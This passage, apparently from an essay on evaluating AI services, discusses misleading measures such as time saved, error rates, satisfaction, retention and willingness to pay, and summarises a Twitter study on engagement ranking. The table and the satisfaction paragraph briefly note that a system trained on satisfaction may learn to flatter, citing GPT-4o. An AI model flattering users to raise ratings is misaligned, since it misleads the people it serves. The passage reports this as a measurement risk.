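| Stated satisfaction | Expectations rise, unhappy users leave, and the system may learn to flatter | Accuracy checks and surveys of former users |
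| Willingness to pay | Dependence and competition raise it | Skills before and after adoption, and what users would pay for nobody to have the service |
| Retention | People stay because they have lost the alternative | Unassisted performance and reasons for staying |
| Unassisted performance | It falls even where people never need to work alone | Performance with the AI, and how often it fails or is unavailable |
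| Effects on non-users | Users' behaviour changes non-users' lives too, so they are a poor comparison group | Places where nobody has the service |

Time per task and total hours can each mislead a firm about what an AI service changed. Danish chatbot users saved time on tasks but worked the same hours. A firm that measured only the time saved would have expected a shorter week, while one that measured only hours would have concluded that the chatbots did nothing. Neither measure shows whether the work that filled the saved time was worth doing.

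More output doesn't settle that either, as the extra applications on the freelance platform showed. Judges could rate a sample of the work without knowing which pieces involved AI. The evaluator should also record how long colleagues, employers or moderators spend on the additional work, because AI may save the author time but take up more of theirs.

An error rate can mislead in the same way. Metz cites a study of nine new urban main road projects. On average the accident rate fell by 18%, but the roads induced 16% more traffic, so the number of accidents hardly changed. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes per answer can still make as many in total as before if people ask it more questions. The rate is the better measure of the tool for each user, but the total matters more to the hospital or firm that has to deal with the mistakes.

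Satisfaction ratings are most useful for finding out what people dislike about a service. They are riskier as a target, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who has stopped using the service, so if the most dissatisfied tenth of users leave, average satisfaction rises even though nobody is happier.

Retention doesn't show why people keep using a service. The developers who didn't want to give up AI for METR's experiment may find it very helpful, or they may have become worse at working without it. Testing how well staff work without AI can help separate these explanations if the firm also tested them before they started using AI.

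A drop in unassisted performance may do little harm if people seldom have to work without the AI or catch its mistakes, so the evaluator needs to know how often they have to.

Effects on non-users are the easiest to miss, because a company has no reason to collect data about people who aren't its customers. One example is the Danish teachers who got extra work because their students used chatbots. The French job-search trial showed that non-users aren't a safe baseline either.

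### Engagement and stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct comparison between engagement and what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to them, for example by replying or lingering. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

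| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader feels better about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but judged by what users said they wanted, it was barely better than a chronological list, and for political tweets it was worse. This doesn't show that people would be happier with the list, because the survey covered individual tweets, not a whole session on Twitter.

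Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from including fewer tweets from the other political side. The tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards opponents as the algorithm's choices. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore be good for the user and still have drawbacks for others. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem, though 20 tweets is a very small pool.

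The study covers one moment, so it doesn't measure adaptation, which may already have affected both lists. People may have learned to write the kind of tweet that the algorithm promotes, and users tend to follow accounts that it shows them. If so, the newest tweets are angrier than they would have been without the algorithm, and the comparison understates its long-run effect. However, experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation, though they couldn't measure changes in what people post either, since everyone shared the same pool of posts.

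If a platform ranked posts by survey answers, some users would probably answer strategically, as they already use likes to shape their feeds. Surveys are therefore more reliable for checking the ranking than for setting it, and a platform could run them on a random sample of users.

### The limits of willingness to pay

Willingness to pay puts time, quality and convenience on one scale, which seems to avoid many of these problems, but it depends on income. A rich customer might pay $10 to skip a five-minute wait, while a poor customer with a more urgent problem might pay $1. A company that went by these figures would serve the rich customer first. British appraisals partly correct for this by using a national average value of time, which values poorer travellers' time at more than they would pay. Goodwin notes that people short of time face a similar constraint, and he has suggested adjusting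 for that too, so far without result.

Habit and earlier choices also affect what people would pay. The Department for Transport acknowledges that people who have already decided where to live and work may have few options in the short term. Someone who moved 40 miles from the office because of a fast road would pay a lot to keep the road, partly because moving back would be expensive. AI users can become dependent on a service by losing skill. The worker in the earlier example finished 10 tasks a day before she used AI, and now finishes 12 with it and 8 without it. She would pay up to the value of four tasks a day to keep it, although it has raised her output by only two.

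Finally, people may pay for a product they wish did not exist. Suppose ten equally good freelancers apply for a job that would earn the winner a profit of $100, so each application is worth $10 on average. An AI tool writes better letters but saves no time. If the other nine use it, a freelancer without it has only a 4% chance of winning, so their application is worth $4. Each would therefore pay up to $6 for the tool. If it costs $2, the usual measure of user benefit, willingness to pay minus price, is $4 each. But once all ten have it, each again has a 10% chance of winning and is $2 worse off than before the tool existed.

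A survey can detect this by asking people how much they would pay to keep the tool while others have it, and how much they would pay for nobody to have it. The freelancers would pay $6 to keep it, but they would also pay up to $2 for nobody to have it, because they would no longer have to pay its $2 price.
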